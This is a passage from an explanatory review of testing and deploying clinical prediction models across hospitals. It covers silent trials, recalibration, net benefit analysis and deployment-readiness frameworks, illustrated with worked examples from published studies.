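The second experiment used real test results. A logistic regression trained at hospital 208 predicted four findings early in intensive care: high BNP, high troponin, high creatine kinase (a sign of muscle damage) and low blood oxygen. Estimated losses for troponin and creatine kinase were fairly stable across hospitals, but those for BNP and low blood oxygen varied. For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low blood oxygen at hospital 199, the new estimates were significantly higher than both the unadjusted source loss and the estimate corrected only for selective labels.

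Nobody knows which estimates were right, because untested patients have no result. There is good reason to doubt all the estimates, because the recorded characteristics covered demographics, admission details and type of unit, but not the chest pain or abnormal heart tracing that may lead a doctor to order troponin. A tested patient is therefore more likely to have high troponin than an untested patient with the same recorded characteristics. A hospital could partly check the estimates by estimating the loss for its own tested patients and comparing that with their actual results, but this wouldn't show whether the estimates for untested patients were right.

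### When similar patients have different outcomes

Since the tester can't check whether similar patients have the same outcomes in both places, the alternative is to find out how much the answer depends on it. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, shift the log-odds of the outcome, much as Thams and colleagues shift the log-odds of testing. Adding η for every kind of patient multiplies the odds by e^η. If a patient's risk at the source hospital is r, the risk for a similar patient at the target hospital becomes

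r_η = e^η r / (1 − r + e^η r).

The expected loss for each target patient is then r_η times the loss if the outcome occurs, plus (1 − r_η) times the loss if it doesn't. For each value of η in a range, the tester averages this expected loss over the target patients.

At a hypothetical hospital, a model would raise alerts for 200 of every 1,000 patients. In the source data, patients who trigger alerts have a 40% risk, and the others have a 5% risk.

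| Odds multiplied by | Patients with the outcome | Alerts that are correct | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 25% | 71% |
| 0.64 | 9% | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 12% | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 60% |

If the hospital wants at least 30% of alerts to be correct, the model stops meeting that target when the odds of the outcome fall below about 0.64 times those at the source. Clinicians may well know whether the outcome affects 9% or 12% of their patients, even though few could say whether a ratio of 0.64 is plausible. Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend using such knowledge to set the range to test. The direction of the shift also matters, because lower odds make more alerts false and higher odds leave more cases without an alert.

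In their own example, the researchers studied patients with stable heart disease. The source was 430 people who had heart surgery after declining to join a randomised trial, and the target was 337 trial participants who also had surgery. About 19% of the source patients died within ten years. When the researchers allowed the target death rate to be anywhere from half to twice the source rate, the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

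Much of that range comes from the death rate. Predicting the correct average risk for every patient would score 0.08 at the lowest death rate and 0.23 at the highest. The model would do worse than this at the lowest rate, where its predictions would be too high. It was probably also overfitted, since the researchers built it from 20 characteristics and only about 40 deaths.

Sometimes the tester has no individual records from the target hospital and knows only how common the disease is there. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) compares three assumptions for this case. The earlier example, in which a model moved from a hospital with 10% prevalence to one with 2%, assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the share of correct alerts fell from 47% to 14%. If the predictive values stay the same instead, the share remains 47%. The third assumption is a compromise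 in which the odds of an alert and of the unmeasured causes of disease all change by the same factor, which gives a share of 24%.

In this case, the known prevalence rules out one of the three. At the first hospital, 2.4% of patients without an alert had the disease. If that rate were the same at the second hospital, the overall prevalence there couldn't be as low as 2%. Even a rough local figure can therefore show that similar patients have different outcomes at the two hospitals, provided the tester judges similarity by the same characteristics.

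### Running the model without showing the results

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions for current patients from the hospital's live data, but clinicians don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with the patients' outcomes. Because the predictions can't influence care, they can't change the outcomes used to judge them. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke's health system runs silent trials after a model has passed tests on past patients.

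Live data can differ from the tidy records that researchers use. *DEPLOYR* reports silent tests of 12 models that predict laboratory results. The models' AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. One possible reason is that some inputs that appeared to be available in the hospital's data archive weren't available when the model had to predict.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger failure at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and included 523 kidneys, 136 of them blocked. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as blocked.

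The model performed poorly on the new images because they were PNG files, while the original images were JPEGs. Applying the same cropping and other processing steps to the new images didn't remove the difference, but saving the processed images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Weighting the original patients by age and side would not have revealed the format problem.

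Specificity was still only 32%, so the decision threshold had transferred less well than the ranking. The researchers then retrained the model with the new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, 75 of them blocked. The AUROC was 0.91, sensitivity was 97% and specificity was 54%. About one in five of the kidneys that the model classified as blocked really were.

### How many outcomes a silent trial needs

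The number of patients the hospital needs depends on what it wants to measure and how precisely. If the true sensitivity is 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 patients with the outcome. The hospital would need 7,000 patients in total if 2% have the outcome, or 2,000 if 7% do. Estimating the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within 10% takes nearly 400 patients with the outcome when it is rare.

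*Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* shows how precise estimates from fewer cases can be. It reports an external test of a model for patients with sepsis, with 328 patients and 85 events. The AUROC was 0.77 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.83), which may be precise enough for some decisions. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, had an interval from 0.90 to 1.64. The paper describes the results as imprecise.

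Repeated measurements of the same patient add less information than measurements of new patients. The 136 blocked kidneys counted in the first silent trial in Toronto came from only 45 children, many of whom were scanned several times. That was plenty to detect a model that had stopped working, but would be a small sample for measuring a modest decline.

A silent trial is much quicker when the outcome is common. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts length of stay. All 1,052 admissions could supply an outcome, because every stay ends. A silent trial can't usefully test predictions of death within ten years against the full outcome, but a few weeks of live data would still reveal missing inputs or an implausible number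 of alerts.

A silent trial also covers only the patients and equipment seen while it runs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* therefore calls for tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before clinicians use the model. Selective labels remain a problem because doctors still decide who gets a test. Once staff can see the alerts, they may order more tests for patients with high scores, a policy shift that a silent trial can't reproduce.

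## What can be adjusted when a model fails?

For the Toronto kidney model, saving the images in the right format restored its ranking of patients, and retraining then raised its specificity. The simplest repair that addresses the cause of a failure is usually best, because bigger changes need more data from the target hospital.

| What went wrong | Repair | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
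| Ranking holds, but risks are too high, too low or too extreme | Recalibration | Outcomes for some local patients | Ranking stays as it was |
| More alerts than staff can answer | New threshold | Local scores, plus outcomes to count missed cases | More missed cases |
| A sensor or data feed gives wrong values | Correction of the input | Paired readings or a check of the feed | Technical work at each site |
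| The model relies on a local habit | Removal or replacement of the input | Knowledge of what varies between hospitals | Accuracy where the habit persists |
| Inputs predict the outcome differently | Refitting or retraining | Outcomes for many local patients | A new model to validate |

### Recalibration

If a model still ranks patients well but gives them the wrong risks, a hospital can recalibrate it. For each predicted risk p, the new risk comes from

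log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of p.

Changing the intercept a raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, and changing the slope b spreads the risks out or pulls them closer together. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* estimates both by fitting a logistic regression to the target outcomes, with the old model's log-odds as the only input. A hospital that wants to change only the intercept keeps b at 1.

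Adjusting the intercept, a, is enough to correct for a pure prevalence shift. The earlier fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplied everyone's odds by 0.18, so a is the natural logarithm of 0.18, or about −1.7.

Changing the intercept is a simple repair that often works. In *External validation and update of the International Medical Prevention Registry*, a new intercept substantially corrected a score for the risk of bleeding in hospital. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* found that the model's ranking of patients was similar across periods and regions but its calibration varied, and changing the intercept gave consistently good results.

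A model's predictions can also be right on average but too extreme. *TyG-CVAI for identifying hyperuricemia* applied a model for high uric acid from one Chinese province to another. The intercept needed almost no change (−0.01), so adjusting it alone would have made almost no difference. The slope was 0.79, which means that high predicted risks were too high and low ones were too low.

One slope can't correct inputs that have different effects in the new population. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* updated a model of fertility treatment in three ways. These are some of its coefficients, the numbers that each input adds to the log-odds of a birth:

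| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | All re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second treatment cycle | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Sperm injected into the egg | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

The new slope shrinks every effect by about a quarter. Re-estimating every effect leaves that of a second cycle almost unchanged, removes that of sperm injection and reverses that of male infertility. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which is the danger of re-estimating so much. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, a new intercept required estimating one number, a new intercept and slope two, and a full refit 15. If the outcome is rare, 100 cases are enough to estimate an intercept that puts the odds within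 about 20% of the right value, but estimating 15 numbers requires far more cases.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a closed testing procedure that helps a hospital choose how much of a model to update. The procedure first tests whether refitting the whole model significantly improves its fit to the local data. If so, it tries a new intercept, then a new intercept and slope, and stops at the simplest version that a full refit doesn't significantly improve on. With few patients, the procedure will often leave the model unchanged, but that may only mean there was too little data to reveal a problem.

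### A new threshold

A hospital can sometimes get the same alerts by moving the threshold instead of recalibrating. After the fall in prevalence from 10% to 2%, a patient with a true risk of 10% has an uncorrected score of about 38%. Raising the threshold from 10% to 38% therefore selects the same patients as recalibrating and keeping the threshold at 10%. But a doctor who reads the uncorrected score would still think the patient's risk was 38%.

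Recalibration is the better choice when the threshold reflects a medical judgement, such as accepting nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. A new threshold makes more sense when staff time is the limit. At the German community hospital where sepsis alerts became more common, staff could have used the scores alone to find the threshold that restored the old alert rate, but they would have needed outcomes to know how many more sepsis cases the model would then miss.

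### Correcting an input at its source

The Toronto model's ranking was no better than chance. Recalibration and a new threshold both preserve the ranking, so neither could have fixed the model, and the images had to be changed instead.

If a glucose sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, the best repair is to subtract 20 from each reading before it reaches the model. Recalibrating the model might restore many of the lost warnings, but the model would then raise too many alarms once someone replaced the sensor. A hospital can estimate the correction from readings taken with both devices on the same patients, without waiting for outcomes.

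Missing measurements are harder to fix. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) combined nine intensive care databases from three continents. Two of them, both from China, had very few readings of mean arterial pressure, which the researchers needed to identify failing circulation. A formula can't recover readings that were never recorded, so a hospital that lacks them has to start recording them or use a model that doesn't need them.

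### Removing a local habit

Developers can delete an input that reflects local habits, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the time of day in their kidney injury model. But deletion sometimes removes useful information or fails to solve the problem.

Removing a predictor whose meaning varies between hospitals may not make a model stable. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Aspirin use is therefore a sign of smoking, but how strong a sign depends on each hospital's prescribing habits. Removing aspirin from the model leaves only chest pain, whose meaning also depends on how many patients take aspirin. The only prediction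 that doesn't depend on prescribing is to give every patient the average risk.

Their surgery estimator keeps both inputs but removes the part of the calculation that varies. Write T for cancer, A for aspirin and C for chest pain. An ordinary model estimates

P(T | A, C) ∝ P(T) × P(A | T) × P(C | T, A),

where ∝ means that the results for cancer and no cancer are rescaled to add up to 1. The middle term contains the prescribing habits. The surgery estimator leaves it out:

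P(T) × P(C | T, A).

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain, and aspirin halves both figures. At the source hospital, 60% of patients with cancer and 30% of the others take aspirin. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the ordinary model gives a risk of 47% and the surgery estimator gives 31%. The surgery estimator still uses aspirin to interpret the symptoms. For a patient without pain, it gives a risk of 7% on aspirin and 3% off it, because aspirin may be hiding the pain.

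The Brier scores of the two models then depend on who gets aspirin:

| Share taking aspirin | Ordinary model | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 60% with cancer, 30% without (source hospital) | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| 50% of both | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| 30% with cancer, 60% without | 0.089 | 0.076 |

Giving everyone the average risk would score 0.090. The surgery estimator does better at the other two hospitals but worse at the source hospital, where aspirin use does help identify cancer. In simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues, ordinary regression was likewise more accurate when the new setting was close to the training data.

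The method needs a causal diagram that marks which parts may change, but it needs no data from the target hospital. An algorithm then checks whether the records are enough to calculate the stable parts, and sometimes they aren't. If the diagram is wrong, the predictions may still depend on local practices.

The 2018 paper has no clinical test. It tested the surgery estimator on real bicycle rental data, using a diagram that the researchers had to guess. The estimator beat ordinary regression in four of eight seasons and lost in the other four. It had the lowest error of the four methods in three of the eight seasons. The later sepsis study offers little more support, since its stable model had a clear advantage only under very large shifts.

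### Predicting when staff will order tests

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its neural network, DeepJoint, condenses a patient's laboratory tests from the first 24 hours of intensive care into a short list of numbers. It uses this list to predict how long the patient will survive, when staff will next order tests and which tests they will order. Using the same list for all three predictions is meant to make it depend less on quirks of timing that help with only one. The supporting theorem covers only tiny changes in the data, and the researchers say that real differences between hospitals are unlikely to be so small.

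They tested DeepJoint on 31,692 patients at one Boston hospital, where medical testing patterns differ between weekdays and weekends. They trained one version on patients admitted on weekdays and another on the same number admitted on weekends, then tested both on other weekend patients. The transfer loss is the absolute difference between the two versions' C-indexes, averaged over repeated resampling of the test patients. The C-index, which extends the AUROC to survival times, is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first.

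| How the model handles timing | C-index, trained on weekdays | C-index, trained on weekends | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts it (DeepJoint) | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.014 |
| Uses timing and missing tests as inputs | 0.707 | 0.697 | 0.015 |
| Uses the number of tests as an input | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.020 |
| Ignores it | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.032 |

These results are for deaths within seven days. Ignoring the timing gave no protection against the shift. But DeepJoint performed almost the same as the simpler model that used timing as an input, and over all time horizons both had a transfer loss of 0.011. The losses in the table have standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.017, so even the gap between 0.014 and 0.032 is uncertain.

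When the researchers reversed the test and used the larger group of weekday patients, DeepJoint's loss at seven days was 0.005, compared with 0.014 for the model with timing as an input. At 30 days DeepJoint had the larger loss, 0.011 compared with 0.004. This is only weak evidence against DeepJoint, because the measure counts any difference between the transferred and local versions as a loss, and DeepJoint's transferred version did better than its local one.

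DeepJoint is promising, but a shift to weekends within the same hospital is mild. Pike found that timing could slightly harm predictions when a model moved from one hospital to many others, and Jeanselme and colleagues have not tested DeepJoint on that kind of move.

### Does robust training solve the problem?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Robust training is meant to prepare a model for shifts, for example by minimising the loss for whichever patient group currently has the highest loss. This applies the worst-case idea to training instead of testing.

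In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested such methods on five prediction tasks. Three were death, long stays and readmission among 212,140 patients at Stanford, and the other two were death in each of two intensive care databases. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They then compared ordinary training with five kinds of worst-group training, separate models for each group, equal sampling of the groups, and choosing the model that did best in its worst group.

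No approach consistently beat ordinary training on all the data, though there were exceptions. Giving every group equal weight in training, for example, improved calibration for Black patients at Stanford. Choosing models by their worst-group AUROC raised the overall AUROC by only about 0.007 and made calibration worse. Some worst-group methods also reduced performance among younger patients.

A likely explanation is that the models were already flexible enough to fit each group, and the remaining errors came from missing information or too few patients, which new weights can't supply. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on those groups or more informative measurements. However, they studied large datasets and groups within the same source, so their results don't rule out a benefit at a new hospital.

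Londschien and colleagues tested that case with 400,000 patients. Their method, anchor regression, penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average in some databases and too low in others. For each database with n observations, it adds

(γ − 1) × n × (average error)²

to the usual sum of squared errors. Ordinary training corresponds to γ = 1, and larger values prepare the model for larger shifts.

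A version based on decision trees, used to predict creatinine a day ahead, reduced the squared error by about 1% at four of the nine databases and 3% at a Chinese children's hospital. These gains were much smaller than the differences in error between databases, but Londschien and colleagues argue that they matter because matching some of them would take data from about twice as many local patients. Choosing γ was also difficult, because the usual method of leaving out one database at a time gave values that were too small for the most unusual hospitals.

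*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains. In predicting readmission at unfamiliar US hospitals, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.51 and the robust methods had 0.54 to 0.62. This is weak evidence that an ordinarily trained model that already predicts well would gain as much, because ordinary training was barely better than chance here and the paper's own method scored highest.

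Local data may matter more than the training method. Londschien and colleagues found that a hospital with very few patients should use the external model unchanged. With more patients, it should refit the model, which in their method means keeping the splits in each decision tree but updating the predicted values. With enough patients, it should train its own model and ignore the external data. For five of the databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once a hospital had roughly 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For two of the tasks at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from 100 local patients.

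*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* also found that external models were useful only when local data were scarce, and that simpler models transferred more reliably than complex ones. Local training matters most when the outcome depends on the hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested a model that predicts which children will need intensive care. The model did much worse at a new site, probably because beds, staffing and local rules help determine who gets that care. Models trained at the new site did very well. However, *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes local implementation as time-consuming and costly.

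### Testing the repaired model

A hospital must test a repaired model on patients whose data were not used in the repair. For example, *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* updated a model that had underestimated the odds of lung inflammation after radiotherapy by a factor of about six. Changing only the intercept left the slope wrong. Changing both gave a calibration intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1. This kind of recalibration always produces those values on the patients used to fit it, so they don't show how well the model will work on new patients.

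Keeping the best of several repairs makes its score too optimistic, as does releasing the best of several trained copies. The more a repair changes the model, the more it needs a fresh test. *Clinical prediction models for patients undergoing total hip arthroplasty* reports that some researchers regard a model with new or altered predictors as a different model that needs full validation.

The simplest approach is to split the local data by time. A hospital with 200 outcomes could use the first 100 to recalibrate the model and the next 100 to check the result. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* says that researchers should measure the original model's performance before they change anything. They need this baseline to tell whether the changes helped.

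The hospital should also repeat the stress test after adjusting the model, because a repair for one shift can make the model worse under another. For example, an influenza model recalibrated in July will predict risks that are far too low in January.

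## How do the results decide whether to deploy, adjust or withhold?

A stress test might estimate that a model's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 60% at a new hospital. The hospital could still be better off with the model if its doctors now catch only half the cases. To decide, the hospital has to measure the harm from missed cases and false alarms on a common scale, then compare using the model with what the hospital would do otherwise.

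### Net benefit

Net benefit provides that scale. It uses the risk at which clinicians would act, written p. If TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients,

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p).

Doctors who act at a risk of 10% accept nine false alarms for each real case, so a false alarm counts for one ninth as much as a true positive. With p at 10% and a disease that affects 10% of patients, a model could do this well under three different conditions:

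| Sensitivity | Specificity | True positives per 100 patients | False positives per 100 patients | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 8 | 9 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 75% | 6 | 22.5 | 0.035 |
| 40% | 60% | 4 | 36 | 0 |

Suppose the hospital's doctors, without the model, catch 50% of cases with a specificity of 90%. Their net benefit is 0.04, so the model is worth using only in the first row. In the second row it beats doing nothing, which always has a net benefit of 0, but it would replace something better. In the third row it is no better than treating nobody. (Treating everybody also scores 0 here, because p happens to equal the prevalence.)

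The gap of 0.03 between the first row and current practice means finding three more cases per 100 patients, with no extra false alarms. A hospital with 10,000 such patients a year would find 300 more cases.

Clinicians and patients may disagree about the threshold p, so researchers often plot net benefit over a range of values in a graph called a decision curve. These plots usually include lines for treating everyone and treating no one (*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, 2025). Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across a range of thresholds (*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, 2019).

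A better AUROC doesn't guarantee a higher net benefit. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had an AUROC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUROC of 0.61. Neither had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood marker, unless the risk threshold for a biopsy was above 30%, and few men would wait until their risk was that high to have one.

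The methods for estimating loss also work for net benefit, because it can be converted to an average loss. If each missed case has a loss of 1, each false alarm a loss of p/(1 − p) and each correct decision a loss of 0, the average loss is the prevalence minus the net benefit, or 0.03 in the first row of the table. A tester can reweight this loss or search for its worst case.

### The comparator shifts too

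A minimum set on net benefit itself can mislead when prevalence changes. If the model in the first row is used at a hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its net benefit falls from 0.07 to 0.005. A hospital that required at least 0.04 would reject it. But doctors with the same habits as before would have a net benefit of −0.001 there, so the model is still slightly better than current practice. The minimum should therefore apply to the difference in net benefit between the model and its comparator, with both measured under the same shift.

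In real data, net benefit depends strongly on the setting. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) compared four models for childhood anaemia in 16 countries. The models' net benefit curves nearly overlapped within each country but differed more between countries. In countries where anaemia was less common, such as Jordan and Armenia, net benefit approached zero at lower thresholds.

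A high net benefit can also come mostly from a high prevalence. In the ovarian tumour data, nearly half the women had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, calculated from the counts, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery on all the women. The model adds only 0.014, which is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women without missing any more cancers.

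### From estimates to a decision

A hospital could proceed in five steps:

1. Fix the limits before anyone runs a test. These include the value of p, the smallest gain over the comparator that would justify the cost of installing the model, and the number of alerts that staff can answer.
2. Name the comparator. It may be the doctors' present practice, an existing score, or treating everyone.
3. List the plausible shifts and their sizes, with help from clinicians who know what is likely to change.
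4. Estimate the difference in net benefit under each shift, with a confidence interval.
5. Choose what to do.

The order matters because people who have spent a year on a model can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. The results then point to one of five choices:

| What the tests find | Choice |
|---|---|
| The gain stays above the limit under every plausible shift | Full use |
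| The gain disappears only under conditions that staff can recognise beforehand | Use restricted to named settings |
| The loss has a known cause that a repair could address | Adjustment and another test |
| The estimates are too uncertain, or depend on assumptions that live data could check | Silent trial |
| The comparator does better under likely conditions, and nobody knows a repair | Withholding |

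To restrict a model's use, the tester has to describe the unsafe settings in terms a hospital can check. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest basing a "warning label" on the worst subsample. For their sepsis model, the label could include a warning for hospitals that order tests for most patients rather than only for those who look ill. A tester could also search for the shift under which the model's advantage over its comparator is smallest, since that shift is most likely to change the decision.

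### When the interval spans the limit

Often the estimate favours the model but the interval includes possible harm. Vickers and colleagues argue that the hospital should still choose the option with the higher expected net benefit. In their invented example, a well-calibrated model for high-grade prostate cancer is tested on 600 men. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for a biopsy in every man. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, but the estimated gain would spare nine men in every 100 a biopsy.

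A statistically significant result could require a very large study. The researchers calculate that they would need about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%, and that even 250,000 would probably be too few at 5%. Meanwhile, doctors still have to decide whether to offer a biopsy to men with a raised blood marker. Insisting on significance would delay useful models and, on the whole, harm patients.

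Vickers and colleagues recommend more validation when the interval includes a substantial harm, but say the doctor should use the model in the meantime.

This reasoning is convincing for a simple formula that a doctor can easily start or stop using. It applies less well to hospital software, which costs money to install and is harder to remove. A hospital also has a third option, which is to run a silent trial while doctors carry on as before. In addition, the interval covers only sampling error. If the tester has mistaken a policy shift for a covariate shift, adding more patients will narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

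Whether a silent trial is worth the delay depends on how likely the model is to be harmful. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 relevant patients a year and would use a model for five years. The model will either raise net benefit by 0.02 or lower it by 0.01, and a six-month silent trial would reveal which. The total gain, in extra cases found after deducting for false alarms, would be:

| Chance that the model helps | Use it at once | Silent trial first |
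|---|---|---|
| 70% | 550 | 630 |
| 90% | 850 | 810 |

At 70%, the trial is worth running because it may prevent five years of harm, but at 90% the hospital loses more by waiting than it can expect to gain. A real trial gives a less certain answer, so waiting is less worthwhile than these figures imply.

### The worst case or the average case?

The hospital faces uncertainty beyond sampling error because it doesn't know which shift will happen. It can judge the model by its performance under the worst plausible shift, or by its average performance across shifts, weighted by the probability of each.

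The two rules can lead to different decisions on the same evidence. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a 2024 meta-analysis of results from many centres, reports relative utility. This is a version of net benefit on which 1 means a perfect test and 0 means the model does no better than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better. Without the blood marker CA125, ADNEX scored 0.50 on average, but the range expected in a new centre ran from −0.44 to 0.79. A cautious buyer would reject the model because of the bottom of that range, even though its estimated chance of being useful in a new centre was 91%.

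Wynants, Riley and colleagues (2018) proposed the method behind such estimates in a symposium abstract. The method models how sensitivity, specificity and prevalence vary together between centres, then calculates how often a model's net benefit in a new centre would exceed that of the better default. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025) used it in *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* to compare ADNEX with the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), an older score that some national guidelines still recommend. Among women who had surgery, ADNEX with CA125 had a 96% chance of being useful in a new centre, compared with 15% for RMI.

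The older score does badly because it misses too many cancers. Its sensitivity was 61% and its specificity 92%, compared with 93% and 77% for ADNEX. If 40% of the women have cancer, the net benefit is 0.36 for ADNEX, 0.33 for referring all of them to a specialist centre, and 0.24 for the older score.

These probabilities deserve some caution because Barreñada and colleagues rated 12 of the 15 ADNEX validations as having a high risk of bias. Most of the studies also took place in cancer centres, so the probabilities may not apply to a small general hospital. Three members of Barreñada's team belonged to the group that developed ADNEX, although independent reviewers assessed the studies linked to that group.

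The argument for basing the decision on the worst shift is that good results elsewhere don't help the patients it harms. If a company sold 500 hospitals a model with a 91% chance of being useful at each one, about 45 of them could expect to do worse than with a simple default. Their patients would bear the harm, perhaps for years if outcomes take a long time to observe. Often nobody has data from enough hospitals to estimate how likely each shift is, so an average weighted by those probabilities may rest on guesses.

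The argument for weighting is that a worst case depends on the limits of the search, and any model will fail if those limits are wide enough. A rule that treats remote and probable shifts alike will also keep useful models from patients. In the earlier example, withholding the model would leave 300 cases a year undiscovered. The harm from excessive caution is easy to overlook because those cases wouldn't appear in any report of harm caused by software.

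A hospital can sometimes decide without exact probabilities. Suppose the model's net benefit will be either 0.07 or 0, while current practice has a net benefit of 0.04 in both cases. The model has the higher expected net benefit unless the chance of getting 0 exceeds 43%. Clinicians may be able to say that the chance is well below 43%, even if they can't say whether it is 5% or 15%.

Restricted use can do better than either rule if staff can recognise the bad conditions. Suppose the conditions in the three rows of the first table have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Following the worst-case rule means withholding the model, which keeps the 0.04 from present practice. Using the model everywhere gives an average of 0.056. Using it only in the first row's conditions and keeping present practice in the others gives an average of 0.061.

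Weighting by probability therefore seems the better rule when a hospital has some basis for estimating the probabilities and can switch the model off soon after it fails. The worst case should count for more when a failure would go unnoticed or do lasting harm.

### RISED and its pass marks

Some researchers have tried to replace such judgements with standard tests and fixed limits. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, propose five dimensions. These are their main criteria:

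| Dimension | What it measures | Default limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Decisions that flip when staff record the same facts differently | Below 5% on average | A common tolerance for errors in validation studies |
| Inclusivity | Difference in AUROC between the best and worst patient groups | At most 0.05 | The "spirit" of a US regulator's plan, and defaults in fairness software |
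| Sensitivity | Decisions that flip when the threshold moves | At most 10% | A view that more would be a substantial change |
| Equity | Correlation between scores and a separate measure of patients' need | At least 0.70 | A convention for calling a correlation strong |
| Deployability | Time to score a whole group of patients | At most 500 milliseconds | The refresh speed of an interactive display |

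"Sensitivity" here does not mean the share of cases a model catches. On each of the first three dimensions, a model passes if the whole 95% interval is on the acceptable side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Equity is only a diagnostic and can't block deployment.

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the tests to six real datasets and one synthetic one. A hospital readmission model passed the reliability test, with 0.04% of its decisions flipping. But its AUROC differed by 0.26 between patient groups, and moving the threshold flipped up to 49% of its decisions. Moving the threshold flipped up to 64% of decisions for a heart disease model built on telephone survey data.

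The flip rate for a threshold change is the share of patients whose predicted risk lies between the old threshold and the new one. RISED starts at 50%, tries thresholds from 10% to 90%, and reports the largest flip rate. In the telephone survey, 21% of people had heart disease, so the 64% flip rate almost certainly comes from lowering the threshold to 10%. Many of those people may have had true risks between 10% and 50%, in which case a good model should predict risks in that range. A hospital that uses a 10% threshold and might change it to 8% or 12% needs the flip rate for those smaller changes.

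The reliability score depends on which alterations the tester includes. In the synthetic dataset, four alterations flipped between 2.5% and 10.1% of decisions. The average was 6.4%, above the 5% limit, so the model failed. If the tester added four more alterations as mild as the mildest, the average would fall to about 4.5% and the same model would pass. It would also pass with the original four if the limit were 7.5%.

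A model with low flip rates may still not be useful. Bellibatlu and colleagues place RISED before a silent trial and a net benefit analysis, so a pass isn't meant to authorise deployment. They describe the limits as starting values that each user should recalibrate, and nobody has tested the framework prospectively with clinical teams. The models' test patients came from the same datasets as their training patients, so the results provide no evidence that a model with a good RISED score will do well at another hospital.

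### The kidney disease checklist

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* uses a checklist of eight criteria, each worth two points, with one point for a near miss. On data from outside the development hospital, the model needs an AUROC of at least 0.85 and an average calibration error of at most 0.10. Other criteria cover the stability of its calibration, differences between patient groups, and how it expresses uncertainty. Publishing the code also earns two points.

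The five models that reached a perfect AUROC on the 61-patient internal test scored only 2 to 4 points out of 16. The outside data came from a Boston database's 100-patient demonstration sample, of whom 97 were usable and 23 had kidney disease. Seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing from the sample, so the study filled them with typical values from the training data.

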